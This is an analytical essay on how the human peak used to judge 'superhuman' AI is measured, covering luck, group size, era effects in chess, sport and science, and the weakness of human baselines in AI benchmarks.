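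Science has the same problem, because a famous paper may reflect a brilliant author or a lucky topic. In a 2016 study in *Science*, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the two. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence of that person's papers. They modelled a paper's impact as:

impact = Q × p

Each scientist has a Q that stays about the same throughout their career. The luck of each paper, p, is drawn from the same distribution for everyone. Scientists who publish more get more draws, so their best paper is usually better even if their Q is no higher.

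An invented example shows how much writing more papers can matter. Suppose the logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two scientists have the same Q, but one writes 10 papers and the other 100. The first scientist's best paper will typically have about 4.7 times the impact of the first scientist's median paper, and the second's about 12 times. A third scientist with twice the Q and 100 papers would typically peak at about 25 times the impact of the first scientist's median paper. A machine with only the first scientist's Q could match that by writing about a thousand papers.

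The machine would then have matched the best humans in output but not in ability. Output matters to someone who wants a cure, provided that somebody can find the one good paper among the thousand. Ability per paper is more informative for judging whether people can still evaluate the machine's reasoning.

### Luck among record holders

Luck matters more at the very top than just below it. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in a 2012 *PNAS* paper that the most extreme performers may be less skilled than those who did slightly less well. In one of their models, players differ in skill and in how strongly each success helps the next. Players for whom this effect is strong are more likely to get extraordinary results, good or bad, so such a result is partly a sign of that kind of luck.

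Two groups can illustrate the effect. Suppose 1,000 steady performers average 60 points, with luck giving their scores a standard deviation of 5. Another 1,000 are erratic, averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 15. About 341 steady performers and 94 erratic ones will score between 60 and 65, so a score in that range suggests higher skill. But about 23 erratic performers and almost certainly no steady ones will score above 80, so the record holder will almost certainly come from the less skilled group.

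Repeated selection can have a similar effect. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of the survivors of a selection process may rise at first and later fall, even if skilled people take as much risk as others.

This reversal happens only when luck affects some people's results more than others'. But even if luck affects everyone equally, the record holder usually isn't the most skilled person. Suppose skill and luck each follow a bell curve and contribute equally to a single score. Among a million people, the most skilled person will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in skill, while the top scorer will be only about 3.4 above, with around 300 people more skilled.

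"The best performance any human reaches" can therefore mean a record or the level the strongest performer can repeat. The difference is small in chess, because a rating averages over many games, but much larger for things people do once or a few times, such as founding a company.

### The best of n people

Even without luck, the best performance depends on how many people try. Let F(x) be the share of a population that scores x or less. The best of n randomly chosen people scores x or less only if all n of them do, so:

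probability that the best score is at most x = F(x)^n

If one person in 100 exceeds a certain level, the probability that nobody in a group of 100 exceeds it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The best of n people will usually be near the level that one person in n exceeds.

The best of n people typically scores about as high as the level that one person in n exceeds. On a power law where the share of people above x is 1/x², that level is x = √n. Going from 100 people to a million multiplies n by 10,000 and the best score by about 100. On a bell curve, the share above x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the best score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. The table gives the average score of the best person in groups of different sizes.

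| People | Bell curve (standard deviations above average) | Exponential curve (multiples of the median) | Power law, share above x = 1/x² (multiples of the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 14 | 125 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 17 | 396 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 21 | 1,253 |

On a bell curve, one person in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The figure for the best of a million people is slightly higher, because the best is occasionally far above that level.

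Lotka's law has an even heavier tail than the power law in the table. The share of authors with exactly k papers falls as 1/k², so the share with at least k papers falls only as about 1/k, and the most prolific author's output grows in proportion to the number of authors, n. If a field grew from 100 authors to a million, its most prolific author would have 10,000 times as many papers as before. Nobody has time to write that many, which is one reason to expect real tails to bend downwards, as Joo and colleagues found they usually do.

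On each of these curves, the human peak depends on the size of the group as well as on human ability. A machine that beats the best of a million chess players has probably met a higher standard than one that beats the best of 200 people who play an obscure game, even if both machines are correctly called superhuman. For the same reason, the best of a few dozen people in an AI test usually falls short of the best in their profession, and the peak can rise just because more people take up an activity.

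The formula assumes that the n people are drawn at random, but participants in real activities aren't. If the most talented people had already taken up chess, doubling the number of players would hardly raise the level of the best players.

### Men and women in chess

Far more men than women play chess, so it can be used to test how much the number of players affects how good the best ones are. In November 2025 the highest-rated woman, Hou Yifan, ranked 115th among active players with a rating of 2620, according to the retailer US Chess Sales.

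*Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* describes an argument by Neil Charness and Yigal Gerchak that unequal numbers of men and women could produce a gap between the best of each, even if ability were distributed identically in both groups. In their example, the ten best of 100 million men would be much stronger on average than the ten best of 50,000 women. If both groups followed the same bell curve, the best man would be about 5.7 standard deviations above average and the best woman about 4.2.

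*Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) applied this reasoning to the 100 best German men and the 100 best German women. The men had higher ratings, but the larger number of male players would account for 96 percent of the difference. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that this left little for biological or cultural explanations.

Critics dispute that figure. The grandmaster Zaragatski (2014) reports that the epidemiologist Michael Knapp considered the statistical method unsuitable and argued that participation explained 41 to 71 percent of the gap, with an average of 66.9 percent. According to ChessBase's *(Why) are men better chess players than women?*, Robert Howard concluded in 2014 that participation numbers couldn't explain the gap and attributed it to a difference in mental ability.

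Any such percentage depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Going from 10,000 players to 100,000 raises the best performance by about half a standard deviation on a bell curve, but multiplies it by more than three on the power law in the table. The curve that fits ordinary club players may be wrong for the top hundred, who are the players the comparison is about.

A performance gap that the number of players doesn't explain isn't necessarily a gap in ability. The Scrabble paper mentions experiments in which competitive pressure improved men's performance but made no significant difference to women's. It also discusses stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when reminded that others expect their group to do badly. The number of players also depends partly on performance, since people who do well or get encouragement are more likely to keep playing.

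The dispute leaves much uncertain about men and women, but the number of players still has a large effect in Knapp's estimates. If far more women played, some would probably be stronger than today's best women, and a few might be stronger than today's best men. The human peak in chess would then be higher without any change in what people are capable of.

### Superintelligence in multiples of the human gap

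The distance from ordinary people to the best matters most when a threshold uses that distance as its unit. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines ASI in this way. On nearly every mental task, an ASI has to be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. It must therefore be three times as far above the median as the best humans are:

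threshold = median + 3 × (best human − median)

More precisely, an ASI with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States at that level. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher by the same two-to-one rule, applied to the best and median human researchers at a leading AI company.

The rule gives different answers depending on how someone measures the gap. In chess, take 2200 as the rating of the median professional and Carlsen's 2804 as that of the best human. The gap is 604 points, so a chess superintelligence would have to be three times that far above the median, at 4012. Stockfish, at an estimated 3653, falls short. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and it is equally valid to measure the same games in odds. Against the median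 professional, an equal opponent has odds of 1 to 1 and Carlsen has odds of about 32 to 1. Tripling that gap gives odds of about 95 to 1, which correspond to a rating of only 2991, so Stockfish is far above the threshold.

The AI Futures Project avoids choosing between raw and logarithmic scales by using ranks. For its superintelligent researcher, it takes the share of people a system would beat and converts it to standard deviations above average on a bell curve. It then measures the gaps in these standard deviations. The result is the same whether a tester records scores or their logarithms, because taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank. To rank a system above every living person, the project imagines drawing unlimited people from the same source, as if from parallel Earths. Its ASI definition refers back to this method.

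The table shows results from all three methods. Every number is a multiple of the median person's performance, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 15 percent of the median.

| Distribution | People | Best human | Threshold, raw scale | Threshold, logarithmic scale | Threshold, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 100 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Bell curve | 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
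| Exponential | 100 | 7.5 | 20 | 420 | 45 |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 21 | 60 | 9,000 | 160 |
| Power law | 100 | 13 | 36 | 2,000 | 4.3 million |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 1,253 | 3,758 | 2 billion | 6 × 10²³ |

With a million people, the requirement ranges from about three times the median to a number with 24 digits. The rank method gives the most extreme result because it goes so far into the tail. The best of a million people is 4.9 standard deviations above average, which puts the threshold at about 14.6. Roughly one person in 10⁴⁸ would exceed that level, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. How well such a person would perform depends entirely on the assumed curve, and nobody can check which curve is right that far out.

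The project's model assumes that "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a less extreme assumption than a pure power law. In the 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Tripling that gap on the logarithmic scale gives 3.7³, or about 51 times the median, while tripling it on a raw scale gives about nine times. The model also includes an upper limit on taste, which lowers the figure of 51 somewhat. When 12 people estimated how much taste varies, their answers implied that each standard deviation multiplies it by a similar factor throughout the upper half of the human range. This slightly supports using the logarithmic scale among humans, but it doesn't support extending the scale to three times the distance.

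The AI Futures Project does address the size of a profession, since a small one might have a weaker champion than a large one. It defines the median professional as the median if everyone who took the SATs had professional training in the task. This removes some of the variation between professions, but unlike the actual median, this one can't be measured. It is also unclear whether the best human comes from the same imagined population. If not, the gap compares a real champion, drawn from however many people took up the work, with a hypothetical median. In chess, the median SAT taker with professional training might be rated 2200, or might be no better than an average player today, at about 1500. That difference alone raises the threshold from 4012 to 5412 on the Elo scale.

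## How the human peak changes from one era to the next

A threshold based on the best human also depends on when that human lived. Today's chess players train with programs that nobody had in 1950, and today's runners have better shoes. A machine could therefore surpass every champion of one era and still lose to the champions of the next. Changes in the human peak are easy to measure in the 100 metres but much harder to measure in physics or poetry, where most of the evidence is about who became famous.

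### Counting the famous

Historiometry is the statistical study of eminent people and their achievements, using historical records. Researchers usually choose people who appear in reference works. Because the dead can't take tests, researchers score them from documents, for example by counting the lines about each person in an encyclopedia or asking several readers to rate each person's biography.

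In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton used fame to compare eras. He counted fourteen illustrious Athenians between 530 and 430 BC, and estimated that they came from about 45,000 free men who lived to 50. In Britain he expected only about one person in a million to be that distinguished. He concluded that the average Athenian was abler than the average Briton by the equivalent of roughly 20 points on a modern IQ scale. But slaves did much of the work in Athens, and scholars copied Athenian books for the next two thousand years. Both could have produced more famous names without any difference in ability.

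The psychologist Catharine Cox tried to measure ability separately from fame. In 1926 she published a study of 301 eminent people, most of them from a list that ranked people by how much space they got in biographical dictionaries. She and her colleagues estimated each person's IQ from accounts of their early life. IQ at the time meant mental age divided by actual age, times 100. John Stuart Mill, who started Greek at three, got 190. Copernicus got about 105 for his childhood, but few records of it survive, and people with less complete records tended to get lower estimates. The correlation between estimated IQ and eminence was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.16 after Cox adjusted for the quality of the records.

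Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003) uses the method on a much larger scale. It covers 4,002 people from 800 BC to 1950 who appeared in at least half of the reference works Murray used for their field. The person with the most coverage in each field scores 100, and Newton and Einstein share the top score in physics. Murray concluded that great accomplishments had become rarer, relative to population, since the nineteenth century.

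Reference works have limited space, so a drop in the share of people they include doesn't show that people became less able. Suppose an encyclopedia includes 100 people who were alive in 1500, when the world had about 500 million inhabitants, and 100 who were alive in 1900, when it had about 1.6 billion. One person in 5 million from 1500 gets an entry, compared with one in 16 million from 1900, even if talent was equally common in both years.

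Social conditions also affect how many famous thinkers a generation produces. In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises a study of 127 generations of European history, which found that creative development depended on whether people had role models, whether their region was divided into many states, and political instability. A generation with few famous thinkers may therefore have had as much talent as any other.

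### Fame and ability

Different reference works tend to rank people in a similar order, and the rankings can stay much the same for decades or even centuries. This shows only that fame is stable, because people who write reference works read one another and can repeat the same mistakes. *Great Psychologists and Their Time*, Metapsychology's review of one of Simonton's books, objects that Simonton never really defines greatness or gives a scale for it, and instead discusses things such as citations and publications.

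Recent figures are especially hard to rank. Authors may give them too much space because their names are familiar, or too little because their work hasn't had time to spread. Biologists, for example, largely ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for more than thirty years. Murray stopped at 1950 to give reputations time to settle, so his method can't identify today's human peak.

Historical records overrepresent societies that wrote a lot down and whose writings survived, and people within those societies who were allowed to study and publish. In Murray's lists, Europe and North America account for 97 percent of scientific accomplishment. Some of that lead is surely real, but nobody can tell how much. For literature, Murray made separate lists for different cultures, so a score of 100 on the Chinese list doesn't represent the same level as 100 on the Western list.

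Even a perfect measure of fame would compare people mainly with their contemporaries. Newton's score of 100 doesn't show whether he could have solved the problems that physicists work on now. Nobody can establish that an AI system has surpassed a level of performance that the records don't contain.

### Chess games graded by engines

Chess players left better evidence, because their moves survive. Their ratings alone aren't enough to compare eras. No one was rated above 2700 in 1981, and about thirty years later 45 players were rated 2700 or higher, but the increase could reflect better play or inflated ratings. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave the order of players unchanged.

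A chess engine can instead grade the players' moves. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) analysed more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. For each move, it measured, in pawns, how much worse the position became than it would have been after the engine's choice. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average error, and Steinitz had the highest.

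Capablanca also preferred simple positions, where everybody makes fewer mistakes. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. Critics objected that the engine, Crafty, was weaker than the players it was grading. Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with a much stronger engine in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca still came first and Steinitz last, though Garry Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov.

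Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, look at the alternatives to each move as well as the move itself, since finding the only good move is harder than picking one of five. Their model predicts how often a player of a given strength will choose each move:

p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, p is the probability of choosing some other move, and δ is how much worse that move is. The numbers s and c describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player rarely makes bad mistakes. Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, and one is worse by 0.5 on the model's scale, or about two thirds of a pawn in an even position. With the values fitted to players rated 2700, the model predicts that they will find the better move about 86 percent of the time, compared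 with 78 percent for players rated 2000.

Regan and colleagues then use the model to estimate a player's average error on a standard set of positions, and convert the error to a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The rating comes from the moves, so it works for games played long before Elo ratings existed. But it can't go above 3571, which is lower than Stockfish's estimated rating, so it suits human players better than the strongest engines.

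The method suggests that ratings haven't inflated much. If they had, players with the same official rating would have played clearly better in the 1970s than in the 2000s. Players rated 2600 scored 2647 in 1976–1979 and 2611 in 2006–2009, while players rated 2300 scored 2277 and 2293 in the same periods. These differences are small and go in opposite directions. The table gives results from *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) for several major matches.

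| Games | Rating from move quality | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Anderssen against Morphy, 1858 | 2121 | 1816–2426 |
| Steinitz against Zukertort, 1886 | 2338 | 2154–2523 |
| Capablanca against Lasker, 1921 | 2667 | 2525–2809 |
| Alekhine against Capablanca, 1927 | 2770 | 2678–2861 |
| Alekhine against Euwe, 1937 | 2400 | 2251–2550 |
| Petrosian against Spassky, 1966 | 2681 | 2608–2754 |
| Fischer against Spassky, 1972 | 2646 | 2505–2787 |
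| Karpov against Kasparov, 1986 | 2841 | 2732–2951 |
| Top tournaments, average official rating 2760, 1996–2011 | 2742 | 2721–2762 |

The human peak in chess has risen by several hundred rating points since the 1850s, but not steadily. Play in the 1927 world championship match was about as good as in the top tournaments of recent decades, while play in the 1937 match was much worse. Single matches contain few moves, so most of the rating estimates have wide ranges.

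A rating based on results against contemporaries can differ greatly from one based on the quality of a player's moves. The blog post *should these quantities be linear* (2023) compares Regan's method, which rates the moves, with ChessMetrics, which extends ordinary ratings back to the nineteenth century. ChessMetrics rates Paul Morphy and Steinitz well over 2700, in line with today's champions, for sets of games that Regan's method puts below 2500. The two can both be right, because ChessMetrics measures how far a player was ahead of the competition.

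The quality of the moves matters more for a comparison with machines. A program that played at a 2500 level would have been superhuman in 1886, but only as strong as a typical grandmaster in 2011.

### Records that level off

Athletic records are even easier to compare, since a stopwatch doesn't depend on the opposition. Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, analysed 3,263 world records in 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007. They fitted curves of this form:

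record at time t = limit + gap × e^(−a × t)

The gap is the distance between the first record and the limit, and it closes faster when the parameter a is larger. The remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction in each equal stretch of time. A new technique or rule can start a new curve, and most events needed two or three curves.

By this method, the average record was at 75 percent of its estimated limit in 1896 and at 99 percent by 2007. Berthelot and colleagues predicted that by 2027 half of the records would be within 0.05 percent of their limits, or 0.005 seconds in the 100 metres. Their range for that date was 2002 to 2120. Desgorces, Berthelot and colleagues (2008), in *From Oxford to Hawaii*, found the same pattern in ten long-running outdoor events, including the Oxford–Cambridge boat race.

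The curve has a limit built into it, so a good fit to past records doesn't prove that the limit is real. Two famous events soon improved by much more than 0.05 percent. Usain Bolt ran the 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, 1.6 percent faster than the record at the end of 2007. The men's marathon record fell by about 3 percent between 2007 and 2023, probably with help from new shoes. The forecast applied to only about half of all events, so these two cases don't refute it. In support of the forecast, Berthelot, Tafflet and colleagues (2010) found in *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement* that 64 percent of track and field events had stopped improving after 1993.

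In *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?*, Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues (2015) found that every swimming event they studied improved after 2000. Much of the improvement came from equipment. According to the paper, high-tech swimsuits made elite swimmers about 3 percent faster before a ban in 2010. The distance a person can cycle in an hour depends even more on the rules. The official record was then about 51 kilometres, but riders had covered more than 91 on streamlined bicycles that the rules don't allow. Drugs have also affected records, and Berthelot and colleagues suspect that athletes who don't take them can't reach some marks from the 1980s and 1990s.

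### The missing .400 hitters

A record that nobody can match doesn't always mean the older performers were better. In baseball, a batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that produce a hit. Nobody in the American or National League has reached .400 over a season since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that .400 hitters disappeared from baseball because everyone else got better. A batting average depends on the pitchers and fielders as well as the batter. Rule changes have kept the overall average near .260, so it can't show whether play has improved. But the spread of individual averages around it shrank as weaker players dropped out and pitching and fielding improved.

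A smaller spread makes extreme averages much rarer. Suppose batting averages follow a bell curve centred on .260. About one hitter in 1,100 would reach .400 if the standard deviation were .045, but only about one in 160,000 would if it were .032. Gould cited fielding records as evidence that play had improved, since they show that players make far fewer errors than they used to.

The same could be true of famous scientists. If most physicists are now excellent, it is harder for one of them to stand out as Newton did, even if the best are at least as good as ever.

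Gould's argument also applies to thresholds that use the gap between ordinary and top performers as a unit, like the AI Futures Project's. If the median chess professional improved from 2200 to 2400 Elo and the champion stayed the same, the project's chess threshold would fall from 4012 to 3612. Stockfish, at about 3653, would then qualify as a chess superintelligence because ordinary professionals had improved.

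### More to learn before starting

In science, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He found that Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most important work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. Longer lives explain part of this, but great innovators also started later. By his estimate, they typically began active research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

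Inventors have responded by specialising more and working in larger teams. The human peak on a narrow problem can therefore keep rising even as each person can handle fewer problems. The best all-round scientist today may know a smaller share of science than their counterpart in 1700 did, even though the collective peak is far higher.

A new theory can reduce this burden by making much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Many of the physicists who created quantum mechanics in the 1920s were in their twenties. Better teaching tools can help too. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) notes that Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 and a half in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2021 the record was 12 years and 4 months. The paper credits strong chess programs, home computers and the internet, which gave children quick access to knowledge that used to require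 a good coach or library.

### Rising and falling test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, so the same IQ score represents different levels of performance in different eras, as does the title of chess champion.

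If the whole bell curve moved up with the average, very high scores would become much more common. Three points a decade for fifty years is 15 points, or one standard deviation, so a score that one person in 740 reached at the start would be reached by one in 44 at the end. Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. He noted that Dutch scores had risen by about 20 points in thirty years, and argued that a gain in intelligence that large should have produced an obvious cultural renaissance. This is Galton's argument about Athens in reverse, and it has the same weakness, since famous work doesn't depend on ability alone.

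The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on skills such as vocabulary and arithmetic. People may have become more used to the kind of thinking the puzzles require. Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found gains among the top 5 percent of American students, but that level is still far below the human peak.

In some countries, scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the generation born in the mid-1970s and then declined. The same pattern appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had children didn't cause it. In the United States, a 2023 study found that scores fell between 2006 and 2018 on several types of question but rose on tests of mentally rotating objects. Neither the earlier rise in average scores nor the later fall shows whether the best performers got better or worse.

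### Players who learned from machines

AI can raise the level of the best humans. The clearest evidence comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year and strong programs became available.

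Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored on average about 0.6 points lower than a familiar move on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves, but Shin and colleagues give reasons to doubt that memorisation explains all of it. The moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 percent of human moves, also improved. Play improved between moves 21 and 50 as well, although nearly every game had reached a previously unseen position by move 21. In another study, a natural experiment described by Bilalić and colleagues, Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not.

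These results concern professionals in general, so they don't measure how much the best players improved. Even if the best improved as much as the rest, Go programs would still be superhuman. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

Chess improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves, half by each year's top 20 players, juniors and seniors, and half by their opponents, with the choices of a recent version of Stockfish. The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available each year. But any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated, so this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement. Only the juniors showed a sudden jump around 1999, when engines and the internet became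 widely available.

The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no clear effect on how well the best chess players played. Magnus Carlsen said AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, had changed his style, but his moves were most accurate around 2012 and 2013. One likely reason is that chess players already had engines about 200 rating points stronger than the best human. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was far weaker than the top professionals, so those professionals had much more to learn from the programs that followed.

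In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn ideas directly from AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that it used but human games lacked. They kept the patterns that another AI system could learn and found chess positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas.

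All four grandmasters improved. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores as 0, 33, 25 and 38 percent before the lesson and 42, 58, 42 and 44 percent after it. Each player saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group, the second set of positions may have been easier, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The experiment suggests that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters became stronger players.

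If people keep learning from AI, a system that is slightly better than the best humans one year may no longer be better the next. This is one reason *From AGI to ASI* uses a 2010 technology date.

### Whether "the best ever" needs a date

The human peak can rise because more people take part. About 240 athletes competed at the 1896 Olympics and about 11,100 in 2004, and the best of a larger group will usually be better. "The best human ever" still refers to a definite level, the highest anyone has reached, but that level needs a date because someone may later exceed it.

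Better methods and tools make "the best chess player ever" ambiguous, because it can refer to performance or talent. A claim about performance still only needs a date, since engines can grade moves from any year. To judge talent, we would need to know how well Morphy would have played with modern training, which nobody can find out. Being far ahead of one's contemporaries doesn't settle it either, because Gould's argument shows that it is easier to stand out when the others vary more in skill. Regan and colleagues avoid the problem by grading only the moves, wherever the knowledge behind them came from. A comparison with AI can do the same, because it concerns what people can do rather than their hypothetical performance in other circumstances.

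Human peaks from different eras are harder to compare when the rules or the problems have changed, because people are then no longer doing the same task. Berthelot and colleagues left the javelin out of their forecasts because officials had changed its weight. Giving a date for the peak helps only if the date also identifies the rules, as in "the best throw with the current javelin."

In research, the task changes every time someone succeeds. Nobody can discover gravity again, and a mathematician today starts with theorems that Newton never saw. "The best scientist ever" therefore does not define a specific level of performance, even if we specify a date. A narrower comparison can still work if everyone gets the same problem, such as a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for fifty years.

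## Who stands in for the best humans in AI tests

The best person in a field rarely has time to take a test, so testers compare AI systems with people they can hire, recruit or look up in record books. These have included a games tester, crowdworkers paid a few dollars an hour, job candidates, freelancers and debate champions. An AI system that beats any of these can be called "superhuman", though most of them perform well below the best humans.

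### One tester and 58 world records

For years, researchers measured game-playing AI on about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. They usually scored a program on each game like this:

score = 100 × (program's points − random player's points) / (human tester's points − random player's points)

On the scale used for Atari games, a program that presses buttons at random scores 0 percent, and one that matches a professional games tester scores 100 percent. The tester had practised each game for about two hours before DeepMind recorded the results. Rainbow, a leading program from 2017, had a median score of about 200 percent, which makes it sound twice as good as a human.

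*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) uses the human world records for 58 of the games. On the usual scale, the records had a median of about 4,400 percent. In a game where random play earns 100 points, the tester earns 1,100 and the record is 44,100, a program with 2,100 points would score 200 percent against the tester but less than 5 percent against the record. Rainbow's median against the records was 4.2 percent, and it beat the record in only two games.

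The record holders played for several hours, while researchers usually stopped a program after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game where the player never dies, a program can earn six times as many points in 30 minutes as in 5. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, it beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit. But its median score rose only from 2.35 to 2.83 percent, so the time limit explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the record holders.

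The tester and the records also represent "human" performance in different ways. The tester was one person who played every game, while the records are the best scores anyone has set in each game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester at all 57 games in the standard set, but beating the world record in each would have been much harder.

### Crowdworkers who vote

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in tests of natural language understanding (NLU). AI systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular test set, but the human scores came from very different groups. For one reading task, researchers hired 2,257 crowdworkers at an average of $3.60 an hour. For another task, they combined the answers of four native speakers. For six other tasks, they trained the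 workers, paid them $23.75 an hour and took the majority answer of five people.

A majority vote measures the performance of a small team rather than one person. If five people each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. SuperGLUE used votes for most of its tasks but averaged individual scores for one, so "human performance" meant a team's score on some tasks and a typical individual's score on another.

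People also answered far fewer questions than the machines did. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89 percent came from 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test. With so few questions, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 3 points, nearly as much as the best AI system's lead of 3.4 points.

Mistakes in the answer key can lower people's scores more than machines' scores. In one question about what affects an object's motion, the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader loses a mark. A system trained on thousands of questions from the same source can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key and score well without understanding the text any better.

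Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but that the tests couldn't show that humans were better either. Language models have improved enormously since 2023, but that doesn't make a weak human baseline any stronger. They also recommended that testers publish each person's answers, which would let others work out how the best participant did instead of seeing only an average or the result of a vote.

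In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. It covers how testers design a baseline, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and document their work. They found that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and AI. Testers still have to choose which humans to use, but the checklist can help them replace "superhuman" with a more precise claim, such as "better than the majority vote of five trained crowdworkers".

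### Fifty-seven candidates

Some newer tests recruit much more skilled people and use the best participant's result as a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model, includes a test of designing biological sequences. Participants receive a set of scored sequences, predict the scores of others, and then design new ones to score as high as possible.

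Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the test to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as from the leading edge of the US job market for people who combine machine learning with biology. It also calls them "candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the test in hiring. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Each AI model got eight attempts, with up to two hours of running tools per attempt.

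Anthropic set two thresholds for a model's average attempt. To pass the lower one, it must beat the 75th percentile of the participants, as about 14 of the 57 people did. To pass the upper one, it must beat the top participant. The table shows results for three of Anthropic's 2026 models, including those it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Model | Average attempt at design | Average attempt at prediction | Best single attempt |
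|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile | Above the 90th percentile | Beat the best human design |
| Opus 5 | Above the 75th percentile | Above the 75th percentile | Beat the top human at predicting which sequences were best |
| Mythos 5.1 | Above the 75th percentile | Above the 90th percentile | Beat the top human at prediction |

None of these results passes the upper bar, which requires the average attempt to beat the top participant. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the company's chemical and biological tests.

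Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 "matches top US labor-market performers" on the task. This is a fair conclusion if "top" means roughly the best tenth of a strong group of candidates. It is less clear how the best of those candidates compare with the best people in the profession.

If the 57 people were a random sample of their profession, the chance that at least one belonged to its top 1 percent would be 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44 percent. Testers would need 69 random people for an even chance and 299 for a 95 percent chance. But testers don't recruit at random, and how people come to take part can matter more than the sample size.

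| How the 57 people came to take part | Chance that any one of them is in the top 1 percent | Chance that at least one of the 57 is |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole profession | 1% | 44% |
| Random draw from the better half | 2% | 68% |
| Random draw from the top tenth | 10% | Over 99% |
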